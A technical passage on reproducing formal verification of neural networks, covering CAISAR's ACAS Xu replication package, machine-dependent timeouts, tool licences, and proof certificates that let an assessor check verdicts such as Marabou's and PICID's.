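The ACAS Xu script then runs three verifiers on ten properties in two forms. With one run for each combination and a limit of 120 seconds, the developers expect it to take around two hours. The average times in an earlier version of their paper, which links to this package, add up to about two and a half hours. Maraboupy's two runs on property 8 took more than an hour of that, so an assessor short of time could skip them.

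Two shorter checks have simple pass conditions. The support vector machine script takes about five minutes and should end by reporting zero errors. The script for two networks in sequence takes around an hour and should reproduce maraboupy's "Invalid" and the two timeouts. According to its instructions, all three verifiers should time out under a limit of, for example, 30 seconds.

The build also applies the two patches that relax Marabou's and nnenum's limits on a network's inputs. Users of the finished image always run these patched versions, so nnenum installed from its own repository may crash on a problem for which the image returns a proof.

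The patches are separate files in the download, so an assessor can read which lines they change. The assessor can also test the patches by running the standard and patched versions on the original ACAS Xu networks. The two versions should agree, because each network has one input array that appears only once in the graph. Any difference would mean that a patch had changed more than its developers intended.

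### Expected answers and actual answers

The artifact's instructions list the expected answers. Each verifier should give the same answer on both forms of a property, or time out, except that maraboupy should change from "Valid" to "Invalid" on properties 4, 5 and 9, and nnenum should crash on the edited networks for properties 2 and 6.

The instructions then state that the verifiers should not disagree on any property, which contradicts the list, since nnenum should still return "Valid" where maraboupy changes to "Invalid". The list also omits the conflict on property 10, because maraboupy gives the same disputed answer on both forms. The earlier version of the paper already contains all four conflicts, so the statement was wrong when the developers wrote it.

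The final paper appeared at the iFM conference on formal methods in Paris in November 2025. Its table has the same 60 combinations of verifier, property and form as the earlier one, plus a column for the main Marabou program. Comparing the two tables gives a rough idea of how well the experiment repeats, although the same team produced both. The verdicts match in 58 cases, and these are the other two:

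| Run | Earlier table | Final table |
|---|---|---|
| maraboupy, property 6, original network | timeout | proved |
| nnenum, property 2, edited network | proved | crash |

No verdict switched between "proved" and "refuted". This suggests that the tools are stable, but it also means that maraboupy's disputed counterexamples repeat reliably.

The records of nnenum's crashes on the edited networks are inconsistent. The earlier table shows crashes for properties 6 and 7, and the final one for 2, 6 and 7, but the artifact's list has only 2 and 6. An assessor who saw a crash on property 7 and relied on the list would conclude that the rerun had failed, even though the developers had seen the same crash. A list with one row for each run would have avoided the confusion. The final paper links to a newer replication package, which is the better starting point for reproducing its table.

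Conferences check such packages to see whether they support a paper. The Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) required artifacts for tool papers, according to its *Artifact Evaluation* (2025). Reviewers first tried to install and run each artifact, and examined its claims only in a later phase. iFM's *Call for Artifacts* (2025) promised at least three reviewers for each artifact and offered an availability badge, which requires only a permanent public copy with an identifier. Reviewers at these conferences do not check whether a property matches an engineer's requirement, so an assessor cannot substitute a badge for a rerun.

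### Why timeouts depend on the machine

A time limit in seconds allows a fast computer to do more work than a slow one. The same verifier with the same options can therefore prove a property on one machine and time out on another, without either result being wrong.

In the earlier table, where the limit was 120 seconds, most of maraboupy's timeouts took 123, 244, 965 or 1,928 seconds, which are close to 1, 2, 8 and 16 times the limit. This is probably because CAISAR splits some properties into several queries and applies the limit to each of them. An assessor who allowed 120 seconds for the whole property would stop some runs long before CAISAR did.

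The same effect explains how PyRAT could prove property 6 in 152 seconds. If it needed two queries of about 76 seconds each, both finished within the limit. On a computer 1.6 times slower, each would take about 122 seconds, and the proof would become a timeout. Engineers can make this risk visible by recording the time for each query and calculating

margin = time limit / time taken

PyRAT proved property 10 in 12 seconds, a tenth of the time limit, so it should reach the same verdict on a much slower machine. For each of the two queries on property 6, the limit was only about 1.6 times the running time.

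The two tables suggest that few verdicts are this close to the limit. Timeouts in the final table start at about 243 seconds, so the developers seem to have doubled the limit to 240. If they changed nothing else, this had the same effect as using a computer twice as fast. Only one of the 21 timeouts in the earlier table became a proof. That is expected of verifiers that split problems in half, because each further round of splitting can double the work.

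Hardware can also change the result in ways that a longer time limit does not fix. α,β-CROWN does much of its computation on a graphics card, so an assessor without one may get only timeouts. A machine with too little memory can stop a run before the time limit. Kaulen and colleagues let each VNN-COMP team choose among three types of rented computer of similar cost. PyRAT and nnenum ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, while α,β-CROWN ran on one with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The organisers also used tiny networks to measure each tool's startup time and adjusted the time limits to compensate. An engineer who reports a competition result as evidence should therefore name the machine as well as the tool.

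One remedy is to limit the number of steps a prover takes instead of the seconds it runs. GNATprove, the proof tool for Ada programs, offers this option, so a slower computer takes longer but stops at the same point. CAISAR's release notes list only time and memory limits. Its users can instead give the assessor a generous time limit, perhaps ten times the recorded time, and any query that times out can be rerun for longer. A change from "proved" to "refuted" should be investigated, starting by replaying the counterexample.

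### Licences

An assessor also needs permission to run the tools, and may want to read their source code. Because CEA-List publishes CAISAR as open source, anyone can inspect the translator, rebuild it or keep an old version working. The verifiers vary more. The competition report by Kaulen and colleagues lists these conditions for the seven tools in 2025:

| Tool | Licence listed |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Gurobi, for certain benchmarks |
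| NeuralSAT | Gurobi |
| CORA, NNV | MATLAB |
| PyRAT | Closed-source CEA licence |
| nnenum | None required (Gurobi optional) |
| SobolBox | None required |

Licences for commercial products such as Gurobi and MATLAB may be limited to one user, one machine or a fixed period, so an archived Docker image that contains α,β-CROWN and Gurobi could stop solving some queries when the licence expires. A university licence may also not cover certification work for a manufacturer. VNN-COMP's organisers required each team to supply scripts that automatically install its tool and obtain any licences it needs. A supplier could do the same for an assessor, but would have to keep the licence valid for as long as the evidence is needed.

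An assessor can repeat PyRAT's runs because the replication package installs it, but its closed-source licence may prevent the assessor from examining the code behind a proof or fixing a fault in an old version. That could matter if the applicant has to qualify PyRAT at a level that requires evidence about its development. CEA-List would then have to supply the evidence. It also develops CAISAR, so the assessor would depend on one institute for both the translation and the proof.

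Of the tools in the table, nnenum is the easiest for an outsider to rerun. It needs no commercial licence or graphics card, and it settled all ten ACAS Xu properties on the original networks. SobolBox also needs no commercial licence, but it only samples inputs. Marabou is not in the table because it did not compete in 2025. Where a result rests on α,β-CROWN or PyRAT and the network is small enough, an engineer could add an nnenum run so that the assessor can repeat at least one verdict without asking for permission.

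Verification of ordinary software has gone further in this respect. Beyer and Strejček (2025) report, in slides on the 2025 software verification competition SV-COMP, that all the competing systems are openly available on Zenodo and that the organisers keep the configurations in a public repository. The verification track had 62 candidates. VNN-COMP's report links most tools to a commit in their developers' own repositories, which identifies the exact code as long as the developers keep the repository online.

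## Can a verdict be checked without trusting the verifier?

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, without trusting the tool that found it. A verdict of "proved" covers infinitely many inputs, and most verifiers return only "unsat" to support it. To check that verdict, an assessor needs a proof certificate, which is a record of the proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

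If a ReLU network can violate a linear property, the violating input is short evidence of it, but nobody knows whether short evidence always exists when no violation is possible. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that a method guaranteeing such evidence would settle a major open question in computer science by proving that NP = coNP. Certificates can therefore be very large, and much of the research aims to shrink them.

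### Multipliers that expose a contradiction

Suppose that a query requires x ≤ 1, y = x and y ≥ 2. Rearranged and added together, these conditions give:

```
 x       ≤  1
 y − x   =  0
−y       ≤ −2
-------------
 0       ≤ −1
```

The last line is false, so no values of x and y satisfy all three conditions. Anyone can check the addition without knowing how the verifier found it.

Usually some conditions must be multiplied before they are added. If the conditions are x ≤ 1, y = 2x and y ≥ 3, doubling the first gives 2x ≤ 2, and the sum is again 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers 2, 1 and 1 are the certificate. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear conditions like these has no solution. They must be zero or positive for inequalities but can also be negative for equations.

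Marabou, the first network verifier to produce certificates of this kind, stores multipliers only for the equations. The checker can work out the multipliers for the bounds itself, because every variable has a lower and an upper bound. It uses the stored multipliers to combine the equations into one whose left side must equal zero, then calculates the largest value the bounds allow for that side. In the first example, the combined equation is x − y = 0, but the bounds limit x − y to at most 1 − 2 = −1, so the query has no solution.

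### A tree of cases

When Marabou splits a query on whether a ReLU unit is on or off, the certificate is a tree of these splits, with multipliers at each leaf.

The toy network f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) needs only one split to prove that f(x) ≤ 1.5 for x between 0 and 2. Let z = x − 1 be the input of the second unit, y its output and o the output of the network. The first unit is always on because x is never negative, so o = x − y. The query looks for an input with o ≥ 1.5, and all the multipliers are 1:

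| Leaf | Conditions to add | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Second unit off | z ≤ 0; x − z = 1; o − x + y = 0; −y ≤ 0; −o ≤ −1.5 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| Second unit on | x − z = 1; o − x + y = 0; z − y = 0; −o ≤ −1.5 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

The checker confirms that the two branches are the two states of one ReLU unit, so no case is missing, and then does the sum at each leaf. It does not have to choose splits or search for anything.

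Some steps derive a new bound from an existing one by a rule rather than a sum. For example, if a ReLU unit's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Marabou records such a step as a lemma, with multipliers that prove the starting bound and the name of the rule that gives the new one. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Isac and colleagues tested this on four properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that 113 of the 180 queries had no solution, and producing the certificates added 5.7% to its running time on average. The checker rejected only 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves, but one rejected leaf makes a certificate incomplete, and the 77 affected 16 of the 113 queries. The general solver cvc5 then proved each rejected leaf in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts on those 16 queries were therefore right, but an assessor would have to trust cvc5 as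 well to accept them.

### Who checks the checker?

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could lead it to accept a false contradiction. The risk in a single sum is small, but a certificate can contain hundreds of thousands of sums.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a system in which a developer can write a program and prove theorems about it. The new checker uses exact arithmetic. They proved that if the multipliers at a leaf pass the checker's test, the linear conditions at that leaf have no solution. They also proved several properties of the code that handles splits and lemmas, but left a proof of the entire checker to future work.

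The extra assurance makes checking slower. The Imandra checker also does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. An assessor who relies on it still has to trust Imandra and the step that converts Marabou's certificate into Imandra's format.

### Smaller certificates and larger networks

On ACAS Xu, Marabou's certificates contained about 302,000 sets of multipliers on average. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to about 53,000 by removing unnecessary lemmas. Some lemmas are not used in any contradiction. Others only make a contradiction larger than necessary. For example, if the total at a leaf is −2 and a lemma contributes −1 of it, the total is still negative without the lemma.

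The smaller certificates cut the average checking time from 66 seconds to 8 on ACAS Xu, and from 27 minutes to about four and a half on image classifiers with 1,750 ReLU units. Without the method, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory at 16 GB. None did with the simplest version, which removes only the unused lemmas.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built PICID, a verifier that combines Marabou with a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver and uses the proofs it produces to speed up its search. Suppose PICID assumes that units 3, 7 and 12 are on and reaches a contradiction. If the multipliers in the proof use only the assumption about unit 7, PICID can rule out every other branch in which unit 7 is on. On average, PICID proved properties 2.3 to 5 times faster than Marabou when both wrote certificates in the same format.

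That format is Alethe, which general solvers also use, so an assessor can choose a checker from another team. Isac and colleagues used Carcara, which has far less code than PICID and calculates exactly, although nobody has formally verified it. The results for PICID on a single processor core were:

| Benchmark | ReLU units per network | Queries proved | Certificates that passed | Average time to prove | Average time to check |
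|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 95 | 94 | 631 s | 503 s |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 64–198 | 8 | 5 | 128 s | 45 s |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 128 | 246 | 200 | 165 s | 67 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 512–1,024 | 209 | 201 | 367 s | 18 s |

Isac and colleagues report that over 99% of PICID's proofs were valid, but that figure excludes 54 queries that PICID settled during preprocessing, before it starts recording a proof. With those included, 500 of the 558 proved queries, or 90%, had a complete certificate that passed checking.

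One failure shows why certificates are useful. For a control-system query, PICID reported that no counterexample existed, although Marabou had found one. PICID's certificate for that query contained "holes", steps it had marked as unproven. Requiring a complete certificate would have kept an engineer from accepting the false verdict.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes certificates that consist entirely of exact fractions. The checker only has to check that no inequality has a negative multiplier, that the variables cancel exactly, and that the total is below zero. Gokavarapu also proves that if a set of conditions on d variables is contradictory, at most d + 1 of those conditions are needed to show it. The "off" leaf of the toy network reaches this limit, with four variables and five conditions. The preprint gives worked examples but no checking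 times for realistic networks.

### Verifiers that produce no certificate

Isac and colleagues write that only a handful of verifiers produce checkable proofs, and they cite Marabou and NeuralSAT. The other three network verifiers that CAISAR supports, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and nnenum, are not in this group. So an assessor has no certificate to check for any of nnenum's nine ACAS Xu proofs.

NeuralSAT's certificates are less detailed than Marabou's, so its checker has to run a floating-point optimisation solver repeatedly to fill in the missing steps. In the comparison with PICID, NeuralSAT proved 135 ACAS Xu queries in an average of 76 seconds each, but its certificates took an average of 47 minutes to check. The checker confirmed only 58 of the 135 results. It ran out of time or memory on 22, and the other 55 had no certificate.

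The fastest verifiers work with simplified versions of a network, and a certificate would have to justify each simplification. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose dividing such a certificate into two parts. One part proves the property for the simplified network. The other proves that the simplified network's possible outputs include all of the original's, so the property also holds for the original. They worked this out for CORA, which merges units with similar ranges, but left implementation and testing to future work.

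Another approach is to prove that the verifier itself is correct, so that its verdicts need no certificates. Isac and colleagues mention a 2026 verifier of this kind, written in the proof system Rocq, but it can handle only networks with a few neurons.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the query that the verifier solved. If a translator fails to convert property 1's limit of 1500 to 3.9911, Marabou can produce a valid certificate for the wrong statement, and the Imandra checker will accept it.

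Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, divides a proof about a system that contains a network into three steps. For property 1, they would be:

1. The network keeps its normalised score below 3.9911 on the rescaled inputs.
2. It follows that the network and its rescaling together keep the real score below 1500 on inputs in feet and feet per second.
3. It follows that the aircraft's avoidance system behaves safely.

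Marabou's certificate covers most of the first step and none of the later ones. Before Marabou starts recording a proof, it reads the network file, converts it into equations and simplifies them. The certificate starts from the simplified equations, so an error in reading, converting or simplifying would not show up in it.

The trusted base of a verdict is all the software that must be correct for the verdict to be believed. For a property that CAISAR sends to Marabou, it includes:

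| Component | What it does | An error that could cause a false "proved" | Does a certificate cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why3 | Turns the annotated program into goals and splits them | It loses one of the goals | No |
| CAISAR's interpretation | Replaces built-ins such as `read_model` and `@@` | It selects the wrong output of the network | No |
| CAISAR's graph editing | Adds calculations to the network file | It subtracts the wrong constant from an input | No |
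| Printers and drivers | Write the query and read the verifier's answer | They write the property without negating it | No |
| ONNX parsers in CAISAR and the verifier | Read the network | They interpret an operator wrongly | No |
| The verifier's preprocessing | Simplifies the equations and bounds | It makes a bound too tight | No |
| The verifier's search | Splits cases and finds contradictions | It accepts a contradiction caused by rounding | Yes |

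The compiler, the operating system and the hardware also belong to the trusted base, as they do for any program. With a certificate, the assessor can replace the last row with the checker, a much smaller program. An applicant who checks every certificate can then argue that only the checker needs tool qualification for that row.

Certificates are valuable because they remove the search, the most intricate part of the process, from the trusted base. They would probably have exposed the false proofs that Marabou's 2023 version produced through its link to an external solver. They would not have exposed an error like the one CAISAR's developers fixed in the conversion from NNet to ONNX, because the verifier would have received the wrong network and could have produced a valid proof about it.

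### Do CAISAR and Vehicle collect certificates?

CAISAR's release notes up to version 5.0 list no support for certificates. An engineer could run a certificate-producing verifier on a query generated by CAISAR, but would have to store and check the certificate outside the platform.

The published ACAS Xu runs suggest that this would not work for properties in the engineer's units, because neither Marabou nor its Python version proved any of them on CAISAR's edited networks. For now, an engineer may have to choose between stating a property in feet, which PyRAT or nnenum can prove without a certificate, and stating it in rescaled numbers, for which Marabou can supply a certificate.

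CVC5, one of the general solvers that CAISAR supports, also produces proofs, but it solved no ACAS Xu queries within two hours when Isac and colleagues tried it. It is an option only for networks with a few dozen units.

Certificate checking would be simpler to add to Vehicle, which calls only Marabou, but Vehicle's cache holds no proof certificates. In April 2025, Komendantskaya listed certificate checking in languages such as Vehicle as future work. If Vehicle stored Marabou's certificates in the cache and checked them whenever Agda requested a result, the proof about the simulated car would no longer depend on the correctness of Marabou's search.

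### Proving the translation correct

A certificate covers one run, whereas a proof about the translator would cover every property that it translates. Let T(S, M) be the set of queries that a platform generates from a specification S and a network M, each of them looking for a violation. The theorem to prove is:

for every S and M: if no query in T(S, M) has a solution, then S is true of M

Proving this requires exact definitions of what S and the queries mean. VNN-LIB 2.0 now defines what the queries mean, except for the function that the ONNX file computes.

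That exception is less of a problem for Vehicle than for CAISAR. Vehicle does not change the network, so a proof about its translation could treat the network as an arbitrary function. CAISAR's graph editing adds operators to the network file, so its proof would also need to define what those operators do. The rescaling in property 1 adds only four: Gather, subtraction, division and Concat. CAISAR's proof would also need formal definitions of built-ins such as `@@`, which have no definition in WhyML.

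CAISAR could produce a certificate for each edit it makes to a network, using the two-part proof that Elboher and colleagues propose for simplified networks. The first part would show that the edited network computes the same result as the original network with its rescaling, and the second would be the verifier's proof about the edited network. The first part should be short, because CAISAR copies the original network unchanged and only the added operators need justifying. An assessor could then check property 1 in feet from the WhyML formula to the final sum at each leaf of the verifier's proof, except for how the verifier reads and preprocesses the edited file.
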